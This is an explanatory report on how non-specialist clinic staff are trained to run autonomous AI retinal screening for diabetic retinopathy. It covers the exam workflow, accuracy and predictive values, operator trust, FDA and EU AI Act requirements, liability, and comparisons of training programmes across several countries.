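# Training non-specialist staff to run autonomous AI screening tests, and how far they trust the results

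## What do staff still do when the AI makes the screening decision?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It often causes no symptoms until sight is at risk, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams for people with diabetes, usually once a year. Many never have one, and Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that less than half of US patients keep to the schedule. Since 2018, clinics have been able to have a nurse or medical assistant photograph the retina in the primary care office, using software that reads the photographs and issues a result before the patient goes home.

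Software of this kind is autonomous AI, which issues a diagnostic or screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The first such system in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. Assistive AI advises a clinician, who makes the decision. A review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, describes a typical test of assistive AI, in which 21 clinicians examined and graded 224 retinal images with and without AI support. With that support, the accuracy of the primary care physicians in the group rose from 79.9% to 85.7%.

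Some services combine AI screening with specialist review. In a Thai national programme, the software produced referrals on the spot while retina specialists read the same photographs as a safety check. Elsewhere, specialists have reviewed only the cases that the AI marked as positive or could not grade. Experience from these services is a weak guide to what happens when the AI is used without specialist review.

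Sources disagree about what "autonomous" covers. On its *LumineticsCore* product page, IDx-DR's maker, Digital Diagnostics, defines autonomous AI as technology that makes clinical and diagnostic decisions without a physician's involvement. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, to mean that no physician reviews the images at the point of care and that the software identifies people who need a specialist instead of giving a final diagnosis. The FDA's 2018 decision, reproduced in full on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, is closer to the narrow definition. It calls the output "a screening diagnosis only" and expects physicians to review the results and advise patients on referral. The software takes over reading the photograph, but someone at the clinic is still responsible for the patient, even though, as Hanhart and colleagues note,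 IDx-DR's maker has unusually accepted contractual liability for diagnostic errors.

The operator takes the image and runs the test. Most operators are non-specialists, people without training in diagnosing the disease they screen for. In US practices they are typically medical assistants. In the IDx-DR trial they were existing clinic staff who had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before. *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives*, an interview study, describes general practice staff in North Denmark who positioned the patient and pressed a START button, while the camera adjusted the zoom and flash automatically.

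### The eye systems on the market in 2026

Four systems have FDA clearance to detect more-than-mild retinopathy, including diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina, without a clinician reading the image. When they detect it, they prompt staff to refer the patient.

| System and maker | First FDA decision | Cameras | Photographs per eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR (Digital Diagnostics) | 2018 | Topcon NW400 (tabletop) | 2 |
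| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 (tabletop) | 2 |
| AEYE-DS (AEYE Health) | 2022 | Topcon NW400 (tabletop), Optomed Aurora (handheld) | 1 |
| iPredict-DR (iHealthScreen) | 2026 | iCare DRSPlus (tabletop) | 2 |

Digital Diagnostics still offers LumineticsCore, and Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. The FDA (2023) cleared the current version of EyeArt, which gives separate results for more-than-mild and sight-threatening disease in each eye. Hanhart and colleagues counted it among the deployed systems in March 2026. The FDA (2024) cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera, and AEYE Health (2026) announced in November that the system had won a Prix Galien USA award. The newest system is iPredict-DR, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 2 July for use by a "clinician or healthcare assistant".

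### One exam from start to finish

In all of these systems, the software decides whether the photographs are good enough and whether they show disease. Staff do the rest, which takes both dexterity and judgement. The IDx-DR trial is a good example because Abràmoff and colleagues describe its protocol in detail.

Staff first have to decide which patients can take the test, because the software has no part in that choice. The test is for adults aged 22 or over who have been diagnosed with diabetes, have never been diagnosed with retinopathy and have no eye symptoms. The trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, anyone who had had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina, and anyone for whom the camera's flash was unsafe, for instance because a medicine made them sensitive to light. Digital Diagnostics also excludes people already under an eye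 specialist's care, and says that patients with blurry vision should see an eye doctor right away. The software only analyses photographs, so staff have to ask patients about symptoms such as floaters and know which answers rule out the test.

Next the operator takes two 45-degree colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision). This takes manual skill more than judgement, since the operator has to seat the patient, line up the eye and take the photograph between blinks. The operator then selects the four images and sends them over the internet to the maker's server.

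The software first checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. It gives the result within seconds. If the photographs fail, the software indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all. The operator has to work out what went wrong with that particular patient and correct it.

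After three failed attempts, the protocol calls for eye drops to widen the pupils. In the trial, the operator waited until each pupil measured at least 5 mm or 30 minutes had passed, and then had three more attempts. About 76% of participants needed no drops. The software recommends drops, but a person must decide whether they are safe, and the AEYE-DS trials excluded people with a history of angle-closure glaucoma or with narrow drainage angles in the eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, assert that only eye care providers can give the drops, which would defeat the purpose in a primary care office. That is hard to reconcile with the IDx-DR trial, which gave drops at primary care sites. The first author also runs the company behind AEYE-DS, whose selling point is that 88% to 90% of trial participants did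 without drops. The Danish practices used no drops at all, and neither did *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial known as ACCESS, in which the whole exam took five to ten minutes.

The exam ends in one of three outputs.

- **More-than-mild retinopathy detected:** staff refer the patient to an eye care professional.
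- **More-than-mild retinopathy not detected:** the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.
- **Insufficient quality:** staff retest the patient at once or refer them.

The third output, no result, can still call for a referral, which is easy to overlook. The FDA warns, in text reproduced by Innolitics, that a patient who gets no result even after eye drops may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy and should see an eye care provider. iPredict-DR includes the referral advice in its output.

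The second output also needs care, because "not detected" does not mean the retina is healthy. Mild retinopathy falls below the threshold, so it gives the same result as no retinopathy. The trade publication Fierce Biotech got this wrong when it reported that iPredict-DR detects mild retinopathy, although the device is cleared to detect disease that is more than mild.

Explaining the result to the patient also takes some judgement. Hanhart and colleagues point out that the primary care provider who relays the result has no ophthalmic expertise to add to it. The patient still needs to hear that the test does not replace a full eye exam, that it does not check for glaucoma, and that it is worth going to any referral appointment. Someone then has to arrange that appointment. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, 64% of young people with an abnormal AI result in the ACCESS trial went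 on to follow-up care, compared with 22% in the comparison group, but about a third still did not go.

### How often is the result right?

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both measures assume we know who has the disease. Clinic staff know only the test result, so the useful measure for them is the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct.

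The IDx-DR trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Suppose a clinic with that accuracy screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have referable disease, and gets a usable image from everyone. The AI would catch about 44 of the 50 and miss about 6. It would also wrongly flag 9.3% of the 950 people without referable disease, or about 88.

| AI result | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
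|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 44 | 88 | 132 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 6 | 862 | 868 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The clinic refers 132 people, of whom 44 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is one third. Negative results are far more reliable, with 862 of 868 (99.3%) correct.

Nothing is wrong with the software in this example. The healthy group is 19 times the size of the other, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than there are true cases. In symbols, with prevalence standing for the share of people screened who have the disease:

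positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence explains why published figures are so much higher than one third. In the IDx-DR trial, 173 of 238 positive results (72.7%) were correct, but nearly a quarter of the participants had referable disease, in part because the investigators sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The AEYE-DS studies did not do this. About 12% of their participants had the disease, and the positive predictive value was between 53% and 68%. Hanhart and colleagues give a range of 12% to 51% for routine screening at prevalences of 10% to 15%. With the IDx-DR trial's accuracy, the formula gives 51% at 10% prevalence and 62% at 15%, so the lowest of these values must come from places where the software raised more false alarms than in the trial, or where the disease was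 rarer than the stated range.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false alarm sends someone to an eye exam that guidelines recommend every year anyway, so the FDA saw no significant risk in it, though its 2018 decision mentions "alarm fatigue". A miss means a year's delay. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and IDx-DR flagged every trial participant in the more advanced grades of the standard severity scale. But it missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, so not every miss is a borderline case.

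If specialists report back, clinic staff will learn that two of every three people they referred had no referable disease. They probably won't hear about the six people with referable disease they sent home until a later exam finds them.

### Trust without a second opinion

Over-trust means acting on an AI result that is wrong or does not apply to the patient. Under-trust means rejecting, bypassing or abandoning an AI whose results are right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of doing one's own checks.

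Most thinking about these errors assumes a user who could have done the task alone. That is a fair assumption for assistive AI, and it lets researchers measure over-trust by recording a clinician's own reading of an image, showing the AI's answer, and counting how often the clinician drops a correct reading for a wrong one. Hanhart and colleagues ask what should happen when the algorithm recommends referral and the physician sees only mild changes. A medical assistant never faces that question because she does not interpret the images herself. If the software overlooks retinopathy in a good photograph and she books the patient for next year, she has over-trusted it by the definition above, even though she did exactly what her instructions require. A warning about automation bias would not have helped her see the haemorrhage.

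The over-trust that an operator can avoid is therefore mostly the kind in the second half of the definition, relying on a result that does not apply to the patient. She might test someone with blurred vision and accept "not detected" as the final answer, or tell a patient that his eyes are fine when the software looked for only one disease. The IDx-DR trial gives a rough idea of how often that reassurance might be false. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. So did 13 of the 26 with deposits or thinning that can accompany macular degeneration. The numbers are tiny, and Abràmoff and colleagues stress that they did not design the trial to study other eye diseases, but a negative result for retinopathy is little evidence that the rest of the eye is healthy.

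Image quality is the one part of the exam on which the operator can form her own opinion to compare with the software's, since anyone can learn to spot a blurred or half-dark picture. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which tested a handheld relative of LumineticsCore, labels the quality check "assistive AI" within an autonomous system. The FDA tells users not to submit poor images, although the software screens for them. An operator who has found that the software rejects bad pictures may well stop checking them before she submits them, which would be automation bias in its ordinary sense. Staff could also neglect the questions about symptoms if they come to rely on the machine to check the eyes.

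Under-trust also takes a different form. An operator can't check the image for haemorrhages herself, so her doubts come from elsewhere, such as a run of false alarms or a colleague's remark. She may then skip the test on a busy morning or tell a patient that the referral is probably nothing. In the worked example's clinic, she would be right two times out of three, but this would still be bad advice, because a positive result raises the patient's chance of referable disease from 5% to 33%.

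## What training do regulators require, and how is it tested?

The US training requirement for autonomous eye screening is a single sentence in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers software that screens photographs of the retina. The manufacturer has to provide "a training program with instructions on how to acquire and process quality images". The rule doesn't specify training hours, a syllabus, a pass mark or minimum qualifications for operators.

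The FDA drew up these conditions when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. No similar device was on the market, so the agency used a procedure called De Novo classification, which creates a new category of device and the conditions for entering it. The FDA calls these conditions special controls. Makers of later systems have to meet the same controls and show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The current wording is in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, and four of the requirements concern operators directly:

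- **Training:** the manufacturer must provide the training program quoted above.
- **Human factors validation:** the manufacturer must test how the training program affects users' performance. In general, this kind of testing checks whether the intended users can carry out the critical tasks with the device and its training.
- **Variation between users:** clinical data must show how much the output varies with the person taking the photographs and with the camera.
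- **Labelling:** the instructions must explain how to obtain good images and how the user's training and handling affect performance. They must also warn staff not to screen for other diseases, and that it is critical to advise patients to get follow-up care.

All four apply to the manufacturer. The section does not require a clinic to train a replacement when its operator leaves, or to send anyone on a refresher course.

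The FDA makes the manufacturer prove that its training works. A fixed number of hours would be hard to justify for a whole class of devices, since a tabletop camera that focuses itself is probably easier to learn than a handheld one. But the protection then depends on what the manufacturer tests. The FDA's 2018 decision, which Innolitics reproduces, lists three risks to health: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to provide adequate images. It lists training and human factors testing as remedies only for the third. In a later passage, the FDA accepts that staff can also cause errors by misinterpreting a result, and it relies on training and the user manual to prevent them. But the training it describes covered only taking and submitting images.

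### How the first system met the rule

IDx, the maker of IDx-DR, developed its training in three phases before the main trial. In the first two, it tested and improved the camera set-up and the imaging steps. In the third, it trained people who had never photographed an eye, and revised both the course and the software's feedback on image quality. It then finalized the materials so that every clinic in the trial would get the same ones.

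Ten participating primary care practices each chose one or more of their own staff, all new to eye photography, as operators. In one four-hour session, the operators learned how to take the photographs, what to do if the software rejected them, and how to submit them. They also certified on a form that they had successfully imaged 10 people. They had no further training during the study.

IDx defined one critical task, capturing four images of sufficient quality. The target was for previously untrained operators to do this for at least 80% of the people who completed the full imaging protocol. That is a lenient standard for a screening service, because a clinic that only just met it would have no result for one patient in five. The protocol also allowed up to six attempts, so an operator could need several tries with most patients and still pass.

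The operators had a success rate of 96%, well above the target. They achieved this without constant practice, as the trial enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017, an average of 90 per site, or about three a week.

Four hours of training was therefore enough for these operators with this camera. The trial can't show that four hours was necessary, because no comparison group took a shorter course or used only a manual. The rule calls for testing the training program's effect, which strictly means comparing performance with and without the training, or before and after it, but the FDA accepted a test of whether trained novices could do the job.

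### Results of the 900-patient trial

The trial had to measure the software's accuracy and the operators' skill at the same time. After the operator finished with a participant, a certified ophthalmic photographer took a second set of images with a different camera. These photographs were taken in stereo with the pupils widened, and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the operator's. The photographer also took a cross-sectional scan to look for swelling. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the AI's result, and the majority decided the grade.

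Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all procedures and 819 had both a reading-centre grade and an AI result. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, for an observed sensitivity of 87.4% and specificity of 89.5%. The better-known figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that corrected the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

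Abràmoff and colleagues say these results exceeded goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be somewhat under 85%. In the researchers' worst case, where the AI was wrong about all 40 people who had no completed grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. IDx paid for the study, and the first author was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. But outside contractors managed the data and kept IDx away from the software during the trial.

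An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop. First, the laboratory set probably contained a less realistic mix of patients. Second, its reference grades came from the same photographs that the software analysed, so the graders could not see anything that the software could not. Third, clinic staff with four hours' instruction took poorer photographs than professionals do. The researchers did not estimate how much each factor contributed. But if the third reason is right, a photograph can pass the software's quality check and still be poor enough to hide disease. An operator's skill would then affect how accurate the results are, as well as how many patients get a result.

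Imageability, the share of patients for whom the system returned a disease result, was 96.1%. Of the 852 people whose reference images the reading centre could grade, 33 got no AI result. The FDA's summary also gives 96.1%, but one passage lists 38 failures among 857 people, which would make imageability 95.6%.

The number of attempts better reflects the operator's working day. The published retry figures follow, with eye drops used from the fourth attempt.

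| Attempt | Pupils | Participants whose images passed at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | 64.7% |
| 2 | Natural | 8.5% |
| 3 | Natural | 3.2% |
| 4 | Widened with drops | 19.7% |
| 5 | Widened with drops | 3.4% |
| 6 | Widened with drops | 0.5% |

The last three rows add up to the 23.6% of participants who needed drops. At the first attempt, 35.3% of participants did not succeed, and only a third of those succeeded at the second or third. Once they had drops, more than four in five of the remaining participants succeeded straight away. This suggests that small pupils or cloudy lenses caused most of the repeated failures, and that better technique would have helped less than drops did. Abràmoff and colleagues found that people with cataracts needed more attempts and more often needed drops. Teaching operators when to stop trying and use drops may matter as much as teaching them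 to aim the camera.

EyeArt's trial reported a higher rate on this measure, but the two rates are not comparable because EyeArt's counts single eyes, while the IDx-DR trial required the images of both eyes to pass. In the larger of EyeArt's two primary care groups, 582 of 654 eyes (89.0%) had usable results at the first attempt without dilating drops, according to the FDA's 2020 summary (also reproduced by Innolitics).

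### Do different operators get the same result?

To meet the requirement on variation between users, IDx ran a separate precision study. It recalled 24 trial participants, half of them with more-than-mild retinopathy, and gave each the whole exam 10 times. The exams were spread across three operators and two cameras, with breaks of at least 15 minutes. Of the 240 sets of images, the software rejected five, all from the same person. In the other 235, 23 of the 24 people got the same result every time. The remaining person had nine negative results and one positive, so 234 of 235 results (99.6%) agreed.

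High agreement shows that the result hardly depended on which of these three people ran the test. The results could still be wrong, since software that misses the same haemorrhage every time also produces perfect agreement. The makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS ran similar studies and found more variation.

| System | People imaged | Operators | Agreement when the same operator repeats the exam | Agreement between operators |
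|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 24 | 3 | 99.6% (all repeats, operators and cameras together) | included in the same figure |
| EyeArt | 31 | 3 | 93.9% of eyes | 90.3% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, one photograph per eye | 22 | 3 | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| AEYE-DS, two photographs per eye | 22 | 3 | 97.0% | 95.5% |

The three EyeArt operators got differing results for about one eye in ten. Most of this disagreement probably doesn't reflect differences in skill, because results also changed in about 6% of eyes when the same operator repeated the exam. A slightly different photograph can change the result for an eye close to the referral threshold. Three operators also have more chances to disagree than two exams by one person. Agreement will be high in a study with few borderline cases, whoever takes the pictures.

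The weak point in all three studies is that each measured variation between users with only three operators, too few to show how badly the least able operator in a large clinic network might do. The main IDx-DR trial gives some further reassurance, since each site had its own operators and neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly between sites. But it could only have detected a large difference, because it had just 198 cases of disease across 10 sites.

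### What the tests left out

The IDx-DR trial validated image capture but did not assess whether staff could identify patients who should not take the test, explain a result or arrange a referral.

The trial's design made it impossible to learn anything about these tasks. A research protocol with a list of exclusions determined who could take part, so the trial did not test the operators' judgement of eligibility. The software sent each disease result directly to the contractor that managed the study, and Abràmoff and colleagues report that staff at the primary care sites never learned the results. Withholding the results was good practice for measuring accuracy, because it prevented the AI's answer from influencing anyone. But it also meant that the operators saw only whether their photographs were good enough, and never had to tell a patient that the software had found disease or decide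 whether to believe it.

Later manufacturers copied this definition of the task. In EyeArt's human factors study, conducted under simulated conditions, the critical task was again to capture four images of sufficient quality. The FDA's summary reports that novices could be trained to do this for a "vast majority" of people but gives no percentage. AEYE Health went slightly further by testing whether users understood the manual. According to the 2022 summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, users had one-time training and practice, of unstated length, after which all of them submitted images and obtained a report. All of them also called the manual clear and easy to use, but someone can find a manual clear without remembering that a patient with floaters needs an eye doctor instead of a screening test.

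The FDA's narrow focus is defensible because photographing the retina is the one task that is new to a primary care office, whose staff already explain blood tests and book referrals. The quality check also means that many operator errors that might have led to a wrong result instead lead to a missing one, which staff can see. This argument is weakest for eligibility. If a medical assistant tests a patient who has already had laser treatment for retinopathy, the software will analyse the photographs like any others, and a negative result will look just as valid. A simulated-use study could check for this mistake with little effort by giving trainees a few patient descriptions and asking which patients should take the test.

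The rule currently deals with these other tasks mainly through labelling. The manufacturer has to print the warnings but does not have to show that operators remember and follow them.

### The 2021 update

In June 2021 the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR that moved part of the training into the software. Operators had previously followed a printed quick reference guide. The new version shows the instructions on the screen, one photograph at a time, and gives feedback on image quality during the exam so the operator can retake and resubmit a picture. It also has a training mode. In a clinic with high staff turnover, this built-in guidance could matter more than the length of the original course, since a new operator gets the same prompts as the one who attended the session.

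Another new option hides the disease result on the operator's screen but leaves it in the final report. A clinic could use this to keep the operator from telling patients their results before the physician does. The FDA's summary, in the copy on Innolitics, lists the option but not its purpose.

The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, provided no new clinical data. It tested the interface in simulated use, in a setting equivalent to a clinic, with people who had never worked with the software. The critical task was still capturing four adequate images. According to the summary, previously untrained operators could do this, but it does not include how many took part or how often they failed. The FDA accepted that the changes did not affect clinical performance, because the steps of the exam and the directions for use had stayed the same.

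That is a sensible way to handle a change of interface, and a new 900-patient trial would have been out of proportion. But simulated use can't show whether on-screen prompts help an operator with a waiting room full of patients, or whether people who learn from the prompts alone do as well as those who had four hours with an instructor. Training in later programmes has varied considerably, and the FDA's files contain no direct comparison of the approaches.

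### Duties under the EU AI Act

The US rule concerns the product, while the EU AI Act also places duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system (here, the clinic or screening programme). Three of the Act's articles matter most for staff training.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies to AI medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Manufacturer and deployer | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 (current wording from 27 July 2026) |
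| 14 | Manufacturer | A design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and override it | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, and oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028, a year later than the original law provided. Medical devices belong to this second group, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) notes that the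 Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk. Guidance written before July 2026 will usually have the wrong date.

Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer, because the Act has a grace period for those already on the market. It generally lasts until the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Articles 14 and 26 might therefore still not apply in late 2028 to screening software that a clinic bought in 2025.

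Until then, Article 4 is the main training duty that the Act places on clinics. The original text, which SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required organisations to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, "to their best extent", taking account of people's experience and training and of the patients concerned. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy. The words "to their best extent" had already made the original duty partly one of effort, so the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* overstates the difference when it describes a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. In practice, a clinic now needs to be able to show what it did to train its operators, but not that they reached a particular standard. Like the US rule, Article 4 does not specify a number of training hours.

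Articles 14 and 26 will require more. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output when necessary. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These provisions are written for overseers who can read the image, which most operators of autonomous AI cannot do.

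The clinic could make the duty workable in two ways. It could limit the operator's oversight to things she can judge, such as whether the patient was eligible, whether the photographs belong to the right person and whether the patient's symptoms call for an eye exam whatever the software found. It could also have someone else oversee the results, such as an eye specialist who checks a sample of them each month. Article 26 allows both, since it requires the deployer to choose people with suitable competence but does not require the operator to be one of them. The second approach costs more, but it is the only one that could catch a haemorrhage the software missed.

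### Who answers for a wrong result?

US law makes these systems prescription devices, so they can be sold only to a physician or on a physician's order. A medical assistant can run the exam, but EyeArt's summary describes the operator as working "under supervision of a healthcare provider".

The FDA expects physicians to review IDx-DR's results, but Abràmoff and colleagues write that the agency authorised the system without any need for a clinician to interpret "the image or results". The two statements are compatible if "review" means reading the report and acting on it, without checking the photographs. A physician who knows the patient's history can notice previous retinopathy or a month of blurred vision. Her review could therefore catch the eligibility errors that the human factors tests did not cover, provided that she does more than sign the report.

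Digital Diagnostics accepts contractual liability for its software's own mistakes. This is easier with autonomous AI because the software produces a result without a clinician reading the photograph. A contract between a manufacturer and a clinic determines which of them pays, but not whom an injured patient can sue. It is also unlikely to protect a clinic that tested someone outside the approved group or failed to arrange a referral after a positive result, since neither is an error in the diagnosis.

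The EU AI Act does not settle the question either. In an essay on AI that helps pathologists classify bone marrow cells, Gitau points out that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the institution. With assistive AI, the hardest question is whether the clinician should have noticed the mistake. A dispute over autonomous AI is more likely to depend on whether the operator followed the instructions, and her training record then becomes evidence. A four-hour course and a form listing 10 successful exams would show that she knew how to take the photographs, but not that anyone had taught her which patients to turn away.

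## How much training have operators needed in practice?

Training for AI eye screening has taken from an hour to about two weeks, according to *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 18 studies by Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025). The four-hour session in the IDx-DR trial is near the short end of that range.

Four papers describe training programmes in enough detail to compare. *Exploring general practice staff perspectives on a teaching concept* (Krogh, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) covers the teaching of staff in Danish general practices. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) covers two hospital diabetes clinics and three Aboriginal health services in Australia. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening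 models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) covers screening at a rural health centre and in people's homes in northern India. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in San Diego.

| Programme | Operators | Training | Competence check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
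| Denmark | 16 staff at ten practices, mostly nurses | One hour: two six-minute videos, a 15-page brochure and practice with the camera | Six tasks during the session, with no set standard to reach | One of the 16 gave up after trying to screen three patients |
| Australia | Nurses, optometrists and Aboriginal health workers at five clinics | About three hours one-to-one, then four supervised clinic sessions | Supervision until staff were comfortable working alone | Missing or ungradable images in 14% of 236 patients |
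| San Diego | Research assistants at two community clinics | Two days: set-up, basic clinical review, software, practice and troubleshooting | Competency checks during the course | None yet |
| India | Three optometrists | 15 days at a teaching hospital's eye centre | Accreditation | 8.3% of 400 images ungradable at the health centre, where people graded them |

These results don't show which courses worked better, because the Australian study counted patients, the Indian study counted images, and the Danish study interviewed its operators without measuring their performance. None of the four studies compared a short course with a longer one.

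### Why the courses differ so much in length

The three optometrists in India had the longest course, at 15 days, even though they were the best prepared because they already examine eyes in their work. The Danish nurses trained for an hour. Course length is therefore a poor guide to how hard the camera is to use.

Much of the difference in training time comes from what each programme taught. The Danish session covered taking the picture and running the software. The Australian training also included an overview of eye disease, testing sight with a letter chart, and giving patients their printed report. Some of the Australian content, such as how to recruit patients and obtain their consent, would be unnecessary outside a research study. The Australian trainer continued until each person felt ready, so the three hours and four clinic sessions are an average of what people needed. The other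 three programmes fixed the length in advance.

Some cameras also took more work to use than others. Australian staff took one photograph of each eye, and the Indian optometrists took two. The Danish practices had a tabletop camera that automated much of the work, whereas the Indian team carried a smartphone-based camera from house to house. The Indian team found that patients moved more at home, most rooms were too bright, and capturing the images took 10 to 12 minutes per person.

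None of the three programmes with results used eye drops to widen the pupils. Leaving the drops out shortens the training, because staff don't have to learn who can safely have them, but it makes the eye harder to photograph. Of the 33 Australian patients with missing or ungradable images, 21 had small pupils.

India also provides the best example of what off-site training can miss. Fifteen days in a well-equipped eye centre had not prepared the optometrists for the lighting and furniture of a rural health centre. Before screening began, about a quarter of 80 trial images from 20 people were ungradable. Daylight was getting into the screening room and making pupils constrict. The team covered the windows, painted the walls and ceiling matte black, hung floor-length curtains and checked the result with a light-meter app. After that, 33 of 400 images (8.3%) were ungradable. Chauhan and colleagues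 credit the darkroom, but the first sample was small and they also brought in adjustable chairs and a height-adjustable camera table. In addition, a retina technician gave the optometrists an extra session on moving and seating patients. An hour of training in the room where the operator will work might help more than another day elsewhere.

### The one-hour Danish course

The Danish teaching concept, described by Krogh and colleagues, is the closest to what a busy practice could manage. An instructor came to the practice, introduced the session and then mostly played the patient, answering questions but not demonstrating the exam. The trainee watched one video on seating the patient and taking the picture, and another on common faults, such as an image that fails to upload. She then practised with the camera and could return to the videos or a brochure at any time.

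She had to complete six tasks within the hour. Four involved operating the camera. In the fifth, she explained what she would do if the camera failed to capture an image, and in the sixth, she judged the quality of four printed photographs, only one of which was good.

The practices then kept the equipment for two to six weeks and screened their own patients. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the staff. All but one found the exam intuitive. That person never understood what the different programs did, and she withdrew because of persistent technical problems. Four people would have liked a demonstration, and everyone said they learned mainly by handling the camera.

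Two of the 16 said they had not assessed image quality when screening patients. One of them had assumed that the machine would alert her to a poor picture. Both had practised judging image quality on printed photographs in training, but they apparently didn't realise that they were meant to keep doing it with patients. Krogh and colleagues concede that their instructions could have been clearer. A course that includes a quality check as an exercise also needs to tell operators to do it for every patient.

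Staff also had gaps in their knowledge of retinopathy. Patients who saw an ophthalmologist regularly sometimes knew more about the disease than the person screening them, which left one nurse feeling "a bit dumb". Three participants worried about questions they couldn't answer. Most were content to pass these on to a specialist, as they do with other conditions. Krogh and colleagues recommend teaching staff what retinopathy is, how it progresses and how specialists screen for it, but see no need to teach them to find signs of it in a photograph.

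Even an overview of eye disease may not be enough to make staff comfortable giving results. The Australian operators had one, but they still told interviewers that they knew too little about eye disease, which made them less confident when discussing results with patients. They had more to explain because their software also looked for glaucoma and macular degeneration. Still, their experience suggests that staff need to practise talking to patients as well as using the camera.

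### Three operators with the same software

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, between February 2020 and November 2021. Two nurses and a medical student took nearly all the photographs. The researchers describe them as trained but don't say how long the training lasted.

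Hunfeld and colleagues set stricter rules than in normal use, to compare the operators on equal terms and to imitate an office with no time for repeats. Nobody received eye drops, and if the software rejected a patient's images, the operator could not try again. Under these conditions, 555 of the 875 patients (63.4%) got a disease result.

The comparison between operators covers 772 of the patients.

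| Operator | Patients | No full set of images obtained | Images rejected by the software | Total without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 474 | 75 (15.8%) | 125 (26.4%) | 200 (42.2%) |
| Nurse 2 | 212 | 7 (3.3%) | 50 (23.6%) | 57 (26.9%) |
| Medical student | 86 | 0 | 25 (29.1%) | 25 (29.1%) |
| All three | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 200 (25.9%) | 282 (36.5%) |

The paper gives the student's rejection rate as 26.1%, but 25 of 86 is 29.1%. It also gives an average success rate of 67.3%, which is the plain mean of the three operators' percentages, so the student's 86 patients count as much as nurse 1's 474. Pooling the patients gives 490 successes out of 772, or 63.5%, which is the better estimate of a patient's chance of getting a result.

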